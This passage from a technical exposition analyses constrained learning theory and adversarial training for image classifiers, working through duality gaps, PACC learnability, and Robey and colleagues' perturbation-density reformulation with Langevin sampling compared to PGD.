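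Requiring a stable prediction throughout $\Delta$ needs no label, but this constraint links the network's outputs at different inputs. A constraint layer processes one input at a time, and nothing in that input shows whether it is an original image or a perturbed copy. Even if each colour value could change only by whole levels, a CIFAR-10 image would have up to $17^{3072}\approx10^{3780}$ perturbed versions at $\varepsilon=8/255$, each with its own condition. The *OptNet* solver becomes impractical at around a thousand constraints.

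Adversarial training contains the same infinite family of conditions. Robey and colleagues make this explicit by introducing an upper limit $t(x,y)$ on the loss around each example:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\le t(x,y)\;\text{ for almost every }(x,\delta,y).$$

The smallest possible $t(x,y)$ is the robust loss, so this is the original problem in another form. Robey and colleagues replace these conditions with a probability distribution over perturbations instead of passing them to a solver.

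## Constraints on expected losses

A limit on an expected loss applies to inputs that nobody has collected yet, so neither a projection nor a constraint layer can enforce it. Training can at best satisfy the limit approximately, and even that fails if the sample is unrepresentative. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) define success under these conditions in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*.

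### Constrained learnability

For problems without constraints, learning theory calls a hypothesis class "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some algorithm, given enough samples, finds with probability at least $1-q$ a function whose expected loss is within $\gamma$ of the best in the class. The algorithm must do this for every tolerance $\gamma$ and failure probability $q$ between 0 and 1, and for every data distribution.

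Chamon and Ribeiro add a second C, for "constrained". Let $P^\star$ be the lowest expected objective loss of any function in the class that meets all the limits $c_i$. A PACC learner must find, with probability at least $1-q$, a function $f$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f(x),y)\big]\le P^\star+\gamma\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(f(x),y)\big]\le c_i+\gamma\;\text{ for every }i.$$

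The same function has to pass both tests. If $P^\star=0.4$, $\gamma=0.05$ and the only limit is 0.6, then a function with an objective loss of 0.43 and a constrained loss of 0.64 is acceptable. A function with losses of 0.30 and 0.70 is not acceptable, although its objective loss is lower.

The definition also covers limits on individual inputs, which the function may violate for at most a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs. Chamon and Ribeiro used such a limit to make an income classifier insensitive to gender. Reversing the recorded gender changed the network's prediction for about 8% of test cases without the constraint and for less than 1% with it.

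Neural networks usually meet only a weaker standard, near-PACC learnability, which adds a fixed error $\gamma_0$ to the tolerance on the objective but leaves the tolerance on the constraints at $\gamma$. This error reflects what the network can represent, so more data doesn't remove it. If $\gamma_0$ is as large as the largest possible loss, every network satisfies the condition on the objective, and only the constraints matter.

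### Enforcing the limits on the sample

Chamon and Ribeiro claim that replacing every expectation with a sample average works for bounded losses whenever the class is PAC learnable. They put the number of samples needed at a constant times

$$\frac{d+\log(1/q)}{\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of errors the class can produce. Halving $\gamma$ takes four times as much data, the same rate as without constraints. They conclude that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning.

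Chamon and colleagues later published the example with two candidate weight vectors, which contradicts this claim. The example meets the claim's conditions, since the losses are bounded and a class of two functions is PAC learnable, but the sample problem almost surely gives an expected loss of 1/8 when 1/16 is possible.

The sample problem would work if making every limit slightly stricter raised $P^\star$ only slightly. Some nearly optimal function would then meet the limits with some slack, so small sampling errors wouldn't exclude it. In the example, both candidates meet one constraint with equality, so any stricter limit rules out both.

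Even where limits on the sample losses do no harm, weights that satisfy them are hard to find. Lagrange multipliers can turn this search into a series of unconstrained problems.

### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

Write $L_0(\theta)$ for the expected objective loss and $L_1(\theta)$ for an expected loss with limit $c$. The Lagrangian combines them using a multiplier $\nu\ge0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\nu)=L_0(\theta)+\nu\,\big(L_1(\theta)-c\big).$$

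The second term penalizes weights that exceed the limit and rewards weights that stay below it. For weights that meet the limit, this term is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is no larger than the objective loss. Minimizing the Lagrangian over all $\theta$ therefore gives a lower bound on $P^\star$ for any value of $\nu$. The dual value $D^\star$ is the largest of these lower bounds, and the duality gap is $P^\star-D^\star$.

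Suppose there are only three models and the limit is 0.6:

| Model | Objective loss | Constrained loss | Lagrangian at $\nu=0.5$ | Lagrangian at $\nu=1$ | Lagrangian at $\nu=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model A exceeds the limit, and C has a lower objective loss than B, so C is the best choice and $P^\star=0.6$. The Lagrangian is $0.4\nu$ for A and $1-0.6\nu$ for B. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $\nu=1$, so the dual value is 0.4 and the duality gap is 0.2.

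No value of the fixed weight $\nu$ makes C the minimizer, so training will return A or B. C has a smaller sum than A only if $\nu>1.5$, and a smaller sum than B only if $\nu<2/3$. A penalty method has the same problem, because subtracting the limit shifts all three sums equally and doesn't affect which is smallest.

The dual value is achievable if one may choose a model at random. Using A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 gives an average constrained loss of 0.6, which is exactly the limit, and an average objective loss of 0.4, which is lower than C's.

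One can also average the outputs of the two models instead of choosing between them. If the loss is a convex function of the output, the loss of $0.6f_A+0.4f_B$ at each input is at most the same weighted average of the two models' losses. If the hypothesis class contained this averaged model, the constrained problem would have a solution with an objective loss of 0.4, and the gap would be zero.

A class that only nearly contains such averages has a small gap. Suppose it can approximate every average of A and B, but each approximation raises both losses by 0.02. To meet the limit, the average being approximated must have a constrained loss of 0.58, and so an objective loss of 0.42. Its approximation has a constrained loss of 0.60 and an objective loss of 0.44. The dual value is still 0.4, so the gap is 0.04, half from the approximation error and half from the stricter limit on the average.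 With a general multiplier $\nu$, the gap is at most $(1+\nu)\cdot0.02$.

### The theorem for constrained learning

Chamon and colleagues extend this reasoning to networks and samples. Let $\hat D^\star$ be the dual value when sample averages replace the expectations in the Lagrangian. With probability at least $1-(3m+2)q$,

$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\le(1+V)(M\alpha+\zeta),$$

and among the weights that minimize the sample Lagrangian at the best multipliers, some $\hat\theta$ satisfies

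$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(f_{\hat\theta}(x),y)\big]\le c_i+\zeta\quad\text{for every }i.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $M$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the network's output.
- $\alpha$ is the approximation error. For every average of functions in the class, some single network must be within $\alpha$ of it, on average over the inputs.
- $\zeta$ is the sampling error, the largest difference between an average loss on the sample and the expected loss. It has to cover all weights in $\Theta$ at once.
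- $V$ is the size of the multipliers, added up over the $m$ constraints. The proof compares several dual problems, and $V$ is the largest of their totals.
- $q$ is the probability that the sampling bound fails for a single loss.

With one constraint, $V=1$, $M\alpha=0.02$ and $\zeta=0.03$, the dual value is within 0.1 of $P^\star$. With $V=10$, the bound grows to 0.55. The constraint may be violated by up to 0.03 in both cases, because neither $V$ nor $\alpha$ affects this limit. If $q=0.01$, these bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%.

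The approximation error $\alpha$ concerns averages of outputs, not of weights. Placing two networks side by side and averaging their outputs gives a network of twice the width, so a class with a fixed width may not contain it. Linear models have $\alpha=0$, since the average of two linear functions is linear.

The sampling error also depends on the number of samples $N$ available for each constraint, and under the usual conditions it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. A limit on the loss for a single CIFAR-10 class can use only 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, so its sampling error is about three times as large as that of a limit on the overall loss.

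### The size of the multipliers

A constraint's multiplier, $\nu$, is the rate at which the best objective loss falls as the limit loosens. If averages of A and B are available, loosening the limit from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the best objective loss from 0.4 to 0.3, so $\nu=1$. When $\nu$ is large, a small change to the limit greatly changes the best achievable loss.

Chamon and colleagues bound $V$ by assuming that some weights satisfy every constraint by a margin of $\xi$. If the losses lie between 0 and $B$, then $V\le B/\xi$. In the three-model example, model B has a constrained loss of 0, so $\xi=0.6$. The dual value is zero at $\nu=0$, so model B's Lagrangian, $1-0.6\nu$, must be at least zero at the best multiplier. This gives $\nu\le1/0.6\approx1.67$, while the true value is 1. Chamon and Ribeiro warn that such bounds are often too loose to be informative.

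The example with two weight vectors shows what can happen without this room. Suppose the sample average $\bar\tau$ is positive. The Lagrangian of the better candidate is then about $1/16+\nu\bar\tau$, where $\nu$ is the multiplier of the constraint it violates, and the Lagrangian of the other candidate is about $1/8$. The dual value rises until $\nu$ reaches $1/(16\bar\tau)$. With 10,000 samples, $\bar\tau$ is typically about 0.003, so the multiplier is about 22. With a million samples, it is about 220. The multiplier grows as fast as the sampling error shrinks, so the dual value remains at $1/8$. If $\bar\tau$ is negative, the multipliers stay small and the dual value approaches $1/16$, but this happens in only half of all draws of the sample.

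### How the proof works

The proof uses a problem that is easier to analyse than the original. This problem allows any function in the closed convex hull of the networks, which contains all averages of the networks and the limits of such averages.

Chamon and colleagues show that the duality gap is zero for this larger problem. They consider all combinations of objective and constrained losses that some function can achieve or improve on, and prove that these form a convex set. The whole set therefore lies on one side of a supporting line, or a plane if there are several constraints, that touches it at the optimum. The slope of this line gives a multiplier for which the lower bound equals the optimum. In the three-model example, the line passes through A and B, and C lies above it.

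If the losses are convex, averaging outputs is enough to prove that the set is convex. For non-convex losses, the proof uses a function that equals $f_A$ on some region $T$ and $f_B$ elsewhere. To obtain the 60:40 mixture, $f_A$ must incur 60% of its total loss inside $T$, and $f_B$ must incur 40% of its total loss outside $T$. The same region must work for every loss and every class label. Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that such a region exists if the number of labels is finite and no single input has positive probability.

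Returning from the convex hull to actual networks adds an error of at most $(1+V)M\alpha$, for the reason given in the three-model example. Replacing expectations with sample averages then adds an error of at most $(1+V)\zeta$, because the Lagrangian contains one objective loss and constrained losses whose weights add up to at most $V$. Adding these errors gives the bound.

The order of the steps matters because introducing the sample first would require the sampling bound to cover the networks' whole convex hull. That hull generally has infinite VC dimension, even if the networks themselves have finite VC dimension.

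### The version for robust training

Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for their problem, which minimizes the robust loss subject to a limit $\rho$ on the nominal loss. For a loss that is convex in the network's output, they state that with probability at least $1-5q$,

$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\le M\alpha+(1+V)\max(\zeta_R,\zeta_N),$$

where $\zeta_R$ and $\zeta_N$ are the sampling errors of the robust and nominal losses. Some minimizer of the sample Lagrangian also has an expected nominal loss of at most $\rho+\zeta_N$.

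The averaging argument carries over to worst-case losses because the maximum of several convex functions is convex. At any input, the worst-case loss of an averaged network is at most the average of the worst-case losses of its parts. It can be lower because the parts may have different worst perturbations, and only one perturbation is applied to the averaged network at a time.

Robey and colleagues have a stricter approximation requirement, though, which is that the approximation must be within $\alpha$ at every input. A network that approximates an average well at most inputs might still be far off at a few, and the adversary could move nearby inputs towards those few.

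In their bound, the factor $1+V$ multiplies only the sampling error. The three-model example shows that it should multiply $M\alpha$ too. Adding 1 to each objective loss ensures that the robust loss is never below the nominal loss, as in robust training. Model A then has robust and nominal losses of 1, and model B has a robust loss of 2 and a nominal loss of 0. With approximations that raise both losses by 0.02, the best feasible robust loss is 1.44 and the dual value is 1.40. The gap is 0.04 even with unlimited data, but the stated bound would allow only 0.02. Chamon and colleagues' general theorem includes the missing factor.

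Robey and colleagues also bound the multiplier. If some classifier has a nominal loss of zero and a robust loss of $R$, the multiplier of the expected-loss problem over the convex hull is at most $R/\rho$. With $R=5$, the bound is 10 for $\rho=0.5$ and 50 for $\rho=0.1$, so a strict limit on the nominal loss can make the guarantee much weaker. A softmax classifier never reaches a cross-entropy of exactly zero, but the same reasoning gives a bound of $R/(\rho-a)$ if the classifier has a small nominal loss $a<\rho$.

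### Bounded and Lipschitz losses

Both results require a bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the network's output. The cross-entropy $-\log p_y$ is neither bounded nor Lipschitz if the network outputs probabilities, because the loss and the steepness of its slope grow without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

A designer can fix this by keeping every probability above a minimum. With ten classes, replacing each $p_i$ with $0.001+0.99\,p_i$ keeps their sum at 1 and the loss convex. The loss is then at most 6.9, but its Lipschitz constant is 990. To keep $M\alpha$ below 0.02, the networks would have to approximate every average to within about 0.00002.

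Treating the logits as the output avoids such a large constant. The cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and it changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the Euclidean norm of the change in the logits. It is also bounded if the logits are. For example, with ten classes and logits between −5 and 5, the loss is at most about 12.2. The class must then contain good approximations to averages of logits rather than averages of probabilities.

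### Uniform convergence for deep networks

The sampling error is a more serious difficulty. The theorem requires uniform convergence, meaning that sample averages are close to expectations for all weights in $\Theta$ at once. Robey and colleagues write that this has been shown for many hypothesis classes, including deep networks, when the loss is nominal. For the robust loss, they point to growing evidence for it but acknowledge that how much data adversarial learning needs is still an open question.

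For a fixed network architecture, the sampling error does go to zero as the sample grows. At realistic sample sizes, the classical bounds are too weak to be useful. One formula that Chamon and colleagues give is

$$\zeta=B\sqrt{\frac1N\Big[1+\log\frac{4(2N)^d}{q}\Big]}.$$

With $N=50{,}000$ and $q=0.01$, a class with VC dimension $d=100$ has a sampling error of about $0.15B$. Since every loss lies between 0 and $B$, the formula is informative only when it gives a value below $B$, which requires $d$ to be less than about 4,300. Networks with millions of weights typically have much larger VC dimensions.

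A sharper formula would not solve the problem as long as $\Theta$ contains weights that memorize the training set, because $\zeta$ must be at least the difference between their expected loss and their sample loss. The bound has to cover these weights even if training never reaches them.

Parameter constraints therefore have a role in statistical problems. Capping the norms of the weights makes $\Theta$ smaller, which can reduce the largest sampling error but cannot increase it. The cap may also exclude good classifiers and so raise $P^\star$. Chamon and colleagues describe a related trade-off, in which simpler models and looser constraints are preferable when data is scarce.

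Their fairness experiment gives some idea of how well a simple model satisfies a constraint on new data. They trained a logistic classifier on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. The constraint allowed the rate of positive predictions for each racial group to exceed the overall rate by at most one percentage point. On test data, the rate for African-Americans exceeded the overall rate by 1.5 points, compared with 13.8 points for the unconstrained classifier. This violates the constraint by only half a point, but a logistic classifier has far fewer weights than an image network.

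### Non-convex losses and neighbouring inputs

The splicing argument requires more of the hypothesis class than averaging does, because the closed convex hull must contain every splice of two of its members, however irregular the region $T$ is. Networks with capped weights fail this condition. If every network in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, so do their averages and the limits of those averages. But a splice can jump from one function to the other at the edge of $T$, and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

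The conflict is hard to avoid because Chamon and colleagues' proof also assumes that $\Theta$ is compact, which bounds the weights and therefore the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network. One could replace the hull with a larger class that contains all splices, but $\alpha$ would then have to cover splices on an arbitrarily fine checkerboard. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can't match splices on a fine enough checkerboard, so its average error would be at least about half the distance between the two functions. The non-convex part of the theorem therefore seems to offer little for ordinary networks, but the convex part, which covers cross-entropy, doesn't need splices.

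The proof also requires the loss at $x$ to depend only on the function's output at $x$, so that each function contributes its own share of the total loss. The robust loss at $x$ instead depends on the outputs throughout the ball around $x$, and near the edge of $T$ this ball contains points both inside and outside $T$.

For example, suppose $f_A$ has a loss of 0 on the left half of the input space and 1 on the right half, while $f_B$ has the reverse. If the perturbations are small, each has an average robust loss of about 0.5. A checkerboard splice of the two, with squares much smaller than $\varepsilon$, still has an average nominal loss of 0.5. But every input has a neighbour within $\varepsilon$ where the splice uses the function with a loss of 1, so its robust loss is 1 everywhere, about twice the average for either function alone.

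A proof for non-convex robust losses would need regions whose edges lie within $\varepsilon$ of only a few inputs, which Lyapunov's theorem does not guarantee. Robey and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a convex loss, and the same argument does not extend their result to non-convex losses.

Chamon and colleagues instead treat adversarial examples as samples from a separate distribution with its own expected loss. If this distribution is fixed, for instance because the perturbed images come from attacks on another network, the loss again depends on one input at a time and the coupling disappears. The resulting guarantee covers that distribution of attacks but not an adversary who adapts to the trained network, since the distribution of worst-case inputs then changes with $\theta$.

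### Finding a network that satisfies the constraint

One can know the dual value without having a good network. In the three-model example, both A and B minimize the Lagrangian at $\nu=1$. A violates the limit by 0.4, while B satisfies it but has an objective loss of 1. The theorem guarantees only that some minimizer is feasible, as B is here.

Making the class richer doesn't necessarily help. When the class contains approximations to all averages, each with both losses 0.02 too high, its best feasible network has an objective loss of 0.44. But at $\nu=1$ that network's Lagrangian is 0.44, compared with 0.40 for A and B, so exact minimization still returns A or B. The dual value is within 0.04 of the optimum, but the only feasible minimizer has more than twice the optimal objective loss.

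Chamon and Ribeiro exclude such ties in the convex hull by assuming that the objective loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The average of two different functions then has a strictly lower objective loss than the average of their losses, and the Lagrangian has a single minimizer in the hull. The later theorem drops this assumption. Cross-entropy isn't strongly convex when the output is a list of probabilities, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class.

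Even feasibility is less certain when there are several constraints. With one constraint, at least one minimizer at the best multiplier must satisfy the limit, because if they all exceeded it, a slightly larger multiplier would raise the dual value. With two constraints, one minimizer may violate the first limit while another violates the second, so there may be no minimizer that satisfies both.

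Suppose X exceeds the first limit by 0.2 and is 0.2 below the second, Y does the reverse, and both have an objective loss of 0. A third model, Z, is 0.5 below both limits and has an objective loss of 1. With both multipliers at 0.5, the Lagrangian is 0 for X and Y and 0.5 for Z. No other multipliers give a higher dual value, because the Lagrangians of X and Y always sum to zero. X and Y therefore minimize the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, but each violates a limit. Chamon and colleagues state their feasibility result for any number of constraints, but this example shows that it needs a further condition when there is more than one. This does not affect the robust problem, which has only one limit, on the nominal loss.

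Training also can't minimize a network's Lagrangian exactly. Chamon and colleagues assume that it gets within some $r$ of the minimum each time the multipliers change. They then show that the Lagrangian at the end of training estimates $P^\star$ with an error of at most

$$r+(2+V)(M\alpha+\zeta).$$

Nobody can measure $r$ for a deep network, because the true minimum is unknown. The paper adds that this result does not make the final network near-optimal or even approximately feasible, and calls this a basic limitation of duality.

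A random choice among the networks from different stages of training does have a guarantee. If training adjusts the multipliers $T$ times with step size $s$, and one picks each of the $T$ resulting networks with equal probability, the expected constrained loss is at most

$$c_i+\zeta+\frac{2C}{sT}$$

for some constant $C$. With a small enough step size, the expected objective loss exceeds $P^\star$ by at most the error bound above. In the three-model example, the multiplier hovers around 1. Each time training returns A, it rises by $0.4s$, and each time training returns B, it falls by $0.6s$. To stay near 1, training must return A about 60% of the time, so a random choice has average losses of 0.4 and 0.6. The last network is still either A or B.

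Random selection requires storing many networks, some of which may violate the limit. Chamon and colleagues report that using only the final network was not a major problem in their experiments.

Training also minimizes the wrong Lagrangian whenever PGD, the attack used in training, underestimates the robust loss. If the constraint is on the nominal loss, the argument for a feasible minimizer still holds, because it applies to any bounded, continuous objective and computing the nominal loss doesn't require an attack.

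A designer can also check the final network on images that played no part in training or model selection. Because the network is fixed, the check doesn't need uniform convergence. For a loss between 0 and 6.9 and 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the expected loss at most 0.084 above the measured average, with 95% confidence. A measured nominal loss of 0.41 would therefore confirm a limit of 0.5. The same check can't confirm a limit on the robust loss unless a certificate gives an upper bound on the robust loss at each test image.

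## The worst-case loss as a choice of perturbation distribution

An attack such as PGD looks for one harmful perturbation per image. Robey and colleagues show that the robust loss equals the largest average loss that a probability distribution over $\Delta$ can produce or approach. This turns the search for a perturbation into sampling from the right distribution. It also relates PGD to random data augmentation.

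### The semi-infinite program

Take one image $x$ with label $y$, keep the weights fixed, and write $\ell(\delta)$ for the loss at $x+\delta$. The robust loss is the smallest number $t$ that no perturbation's loss exceeds:

$$\min_t\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\ell(\delta)\le t\;\text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta.$$

If $\Delta$ contained only three perturbations, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer would be $t=0.9$. A ball contains infinitely many perturbations, so the problem has one unknown and infinitely many constraints, which makes it a semi-infinite program.

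When training on $N$ images, the unknowns are the weights and one bound per image, so there are finitely many. For the whole data distribution, the bounds become the function $t(x,y)$ that Robey and colleagues introduced. Their problem is linear in $t$, but the loss is still non-convex in the weights.

The 2021 paper requires the bound for almost every $\delta$, so the bound may fail on a set of zero volume. Robey's thesis requires it for every $\delta$. The two conditions agree if the loss is continuous, because a loss above $t$ at one point of a ball is also above $t$ in a nearby region of the ball with nonzero volume.

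### From multipliers to a density

A Lagrangian attaches a multiplier to every constraint. Here there is one constraint per perturbation, so the multipliers form a function $\lambda(\delta)\ge0$:

$$t+\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\big[\ell(\delta)-t\big]\,d\delta\;=\;t\Big(1-\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta\Big)+\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,\ell(\delta)\,d\delta.$$

Minimizing over $t$ gives a lower bound on the robust loss. This bound is useful only if the multipliers add up to exactly 1. Otherwise the expression can be made arbitrarily low by taking $t$ very negative when the total is less than 1, or very large when it is more than 1. When the total is 1, $t$ cancels and the multipliers, being non-negative, form a probability density. The remaining term is the average loss under that density.

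With the three perturbations above, the multipliers are three weights that add up to 1. The weighted average is largest, at 0.9, when all the weight is on the third perturbation.

Proposition 3.1 of Robey and colleagues applies the same calculation to every image at once. The density may differ from image to image, so it becomes $\lambda(\delta\,|\,x,y)$:

$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]=\min_\theta\,\max_\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\cdot|x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big].$$

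This step has no duality gap, even for a deep network, because the weights are fixed and the problem is linear in everything else. So the richness of the hypothesis class doesn't matter here, although it did for the limit on the nominal loss.

Optimizing over a distribution $\lambda$ instead of a single perturbation $\delta$ turns a non-concave inner problem into a linear one. But for a CIFAR-10 image, the unknown becomes a function of 3,072 variables instead of a list of 3,072 numbers.

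### The threshold and the scale

Proposition 3.2 gives a formula for the best density when the square of the loss has a finite integral, as it does for any bounded loss on a ball:

$$\lambda^\star(\delta)=\Big[\frac{\ell(\delta)-\mu}{\gamma}\Big]_+,\qquad\gamma=\int_\Delta\big[\ell(\delta)-\mu\big]_+\,d\delta.$$

The symbol $[z]_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Perturbations whose loss does not exceed the threshold $\mu$ have density zero. Above the threshold, the density is proportional to the excess loss. The scale $\gamma$ is the total excess, and dividing by it makes the density integrate to 1. Both $\mu$ and $\gamma$ depend on the image, its label and the current weights.

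The formula comes from a problem with an extra condition, $\int\lambda^2\le c$, which limits how concentrated the density may be. A density that is uniform on an interval of width $w$ has height $1/w$ and squared norm $1/w$, so a narrower density needs a larger $c$. Attach a multiplier $\gamma/2$ to this cap and a multiplier $\mu$ to the condition that the density integrates to 1. At each $\delta$ one then chooses $\lambda\ge0$ to maximize

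$$\ell(\delta)\,\lambda-\mu\,\lambda-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lambda^2.$$

The derivative is zero at $\lambda=(\ell(\delta)-\mu)/\gamma$. If this value is negative, the best permitted choice is $\lambda=0$, which gives the formula above.

### A loss on an interval

Suppose $\Delta$ is the interval from 0 to 1 and the loss is $\ell(\delta)=\delta$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=1$, and the robust loss is 1. For a threshold between 0 and 1, the scale is

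$$\gamma=\int_\mu^1(\delta-\mu)\,d\delta=\frac{(1-\mu)^2}{2},$$

and the expected loss is

$$\frac1\gamma\int_\mu^1\delta\,(\delta-\mu)\,d\delta=\frac{2+\mu}{3}.$$

The squared norm of the density is $4/(3(1-\mu))$. A negative threshold is also possible and brings the density closer to uniform.

| Density | Scale $\gamma$ | Squared norm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | – | 1 | 0.5 |
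| $\mu=-1$ | 1.5 | 1.04 | 0.556 |
| $\mu=0$ | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.667 |
| $\mu=0.7$ | 0.045 | 4.44 | 0.9 |
| $\mu=0.97$ | 0.00045 | 44.4 | 0.99 |

Each of these densities has the highest expected loss of any density with the same squared norm. For example, a uniform density from 0.775 to 1 also has a squared norm of 4.44, but its expected loss is 0.8875, slightly below 0.9.

The expected loss approaches 1 as $\mu$ approaches 1, but no density makes it exactly 1. The gap is the average of $1-\delta$. Because $1-\delta$ is positive except at $\delta=1$, and a density gives that point zero probability, the gap is always positive. Only a point mass at $\delta=1$, which is not a density, would give an expected loss of exactly 1.

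### A supremum instead of a maximum

Robey and colleagues write the inner problem as a maximum over densities. They call the optimal distribution "non-atomic", meaning that no single perturbation has positive probability, and conclude that solving the robust problem doesn't require finding worst-case perturbations. Robey's thesis keeps this wording.

The interval example contradicts the claim that an optimal density exists. When the worst perturbation is an isolated point, densities can approach the inner problem's supremum but not reach it. An optimal density can exist if the loss is at its highest throughout a region of positive volume. For example, if every $\delta$ above 0.8 had a loss of 0.8, the uniform density from 0.8 to 1 would attain the maximum.

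The proof of Proposition 3.2 introduces the cap $c$ by noting that an optimal density must have a finite squared norm, which assumes that an optimal density exists. Without that assumption, the formula gives a solution only to the problem with the cap, and the expected loss under that solution can be well below the robust loss, as the table shows.

*Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (Moro and Chamon, 2024) states the result more carefully, using a supremum instead of a maximum. For any positive tolerance, there is a threshold $\mu$ whose density has an expected loss within that tolerance of the supremum. Proposition 3.1 holds with the same change, so the two training problems are still equal.

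The claim that worst-case perturbations are unnecessary also needs qualification. An exact maximizer isn't necessary, but anyone who can sample from a density whose expected loss is close to the robust loss can find nearly worst perturbations. For example, if the expected loss is within 0.01 of the robust loss, then by Markov's inequality a random draw has a loss within 0.1 of the worst with probability at least 90%.

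### Data augmentation as a fixed density

A designer can also fix the density in advance instead of adapting it to the network. Robey and colleagues point out that a Gaussian density with a fixed covariance turns the training problem into ordinary data augmentation, in which the network trains on images with added random noise. They give the same interpretation of augmentation methods that delete or replace random patches of an image.

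If perturbations are drawn from a fixed density supported inside $\Delta$, the expected loss is a lower bound on the robust loss. Training on the expected loss lowers this bound, but the robust loss may stay high. Gaussian noise doesn't meet the support condition unless it is truncated to $\Delta$.

The bound can be very loose for images. In a linear classifier, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, while a uniform random perturbation changes it by a random amount with standard deviation $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt3$. If all 3,072 weights have the same magnitude, the worst-case drop is 96 times that standard deviation. A classifier can therefore tolerate almost any random noise of a given size and still fail under an attack of the same size.

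### Langevin sampling

The formula for $\lambda^\star$ adapts the density to the network, but nobody knows the right $\mu$ and $\gamma$ for each image beforehand. Robey and colleagues therefore set $\mu=0$, which makes the density proportional to the loss:

$$\lambda(\delta)=\frac{\ell(\delta)}{\int_\Delta\ell(\delta')\,d\delta'}.$$

They call this density over-smoothed because it gives some probability to every perturbation with a positive loss. In the interval example, the density is $2\delta$ and the expected loss is 0.667.

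The integral in the denominator is far too hard to compute for an image. Langevin sampling avoids it by using only the gradient of $\log\lambda$. The denominator doesn't depend on $\delta$, so this gradient equals the gradient of $\log\ell$. The standard form of the method repeats a gradient step with added noise:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\log\ell(\delta)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\Big].$$

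Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise and $T$ is the temperature, which sets the amount of noise. In the interval example, the gradient of $\log\delta$ at $\delta=0.5$ is 2. With $\eta=0.01$ and $T=1$, the gradient moves the point up by 0.02, and the noise moves it by about 0.14 in either direction. The gradient steps are small but consistently upward, so over a long run the point spends more time where the loss is high.

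With small steps, the points visited over a long run at temperature $T$ follow a density proportional to $\ell(\delta)^{1/T}$, which becomes more concentrated as $T$ falls. At $T=1$, this is the over-smoothed density. In the interval example, the expected loss is $(1+T)/(1+2T)$, which rises from 0.667 at $T=1$ to 0.917 at $T=0.1$ and 0.990 at $T=0.01$.

Robey and colleagues use a variant with noise from a Laplace distribution:

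$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\ell(\delta)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\big)\Big].$$

Before the projection, every pixel value moves by exactly $\eta$, and the noise can only reverse its direction. (The algorithm listing in the 2021 paper omits the sign function, but the listing in the thesis includes it.)

PGD is the zero-temperature version of this sampler if both use the same loss. At $T=0$ the noise disappears. The gradient of $\log\ell$ is the gradient of $\ell$ divided by $\ell$, which is positive, so the two gradients have the same signs and the update becomes the PGD step. A single step gives FGSM.

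The settings that worked best were close to this limit. Robey and colleagues set the noise coefficient $\sqrt{2\eta T}$ to 0.001 on MNIST and 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, where they report that robustness began to fall at higher values. Noise this small usually reverses a pixel's direction only if the gradient of $\log\ell$ is about as small there, so in practice the method is much closer to a slightly noisy search than to a sampler for the over-smoothed density.

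Robey and colleagues also compared the perturbations on MNIST by projecting them onto the two directions in which the images vary most. Their perturbations varied less along the second direction than those of PGD and FGSM, which they take as a sign of stronger attacks. This is weak evidence, because the loss need not rise quickly in the directions in which images vary a lot. According to the thesis, their search on MNIST also used a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The contrast with PGD may therefore come from the loss rather than the noise.

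### A density that changes with the weights

Replacing the maximum with an average keeps the nested structure of adversarial training, because the density depends on the loss and therefore on $\theta$. Each training step samples perturbations for the current weights, then holds them fixed and lowers the loss on them, as adversarial training does with the output of PGD.

For the density that solves the capped problem, Danskin's theorem supports this procedure under its usual smoothness conditions. The over-smoothed density is different because its concentration changes with the weights. Suppose the loss is 1 on half of $\Delta$ and $a$ on the other half. The expected loss under the over-smoothed density is

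$$\frac{1+a^2}{1+a}.$$

Lowering $a$ from 0.4 to 0 is an improvement, but it raises this expected loss from 0.83 to 1 because all the probability moves to the half where the loss is still 1. A training step that holds the samples fixed would still make this improvement, but it doesn't minimize the over-smoothed expected loss.

Robey and colleagues claim that another advantage of the new form is that it makes the training problem convex for models that are linear in their weights, such as logistic regression. But with a convex loss, the original problem is already convex in the weights, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. The difficulty for such models is searching over $\delta$, which the new form replaces with the difficulty of sampling.

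### Sampling in many dimensions

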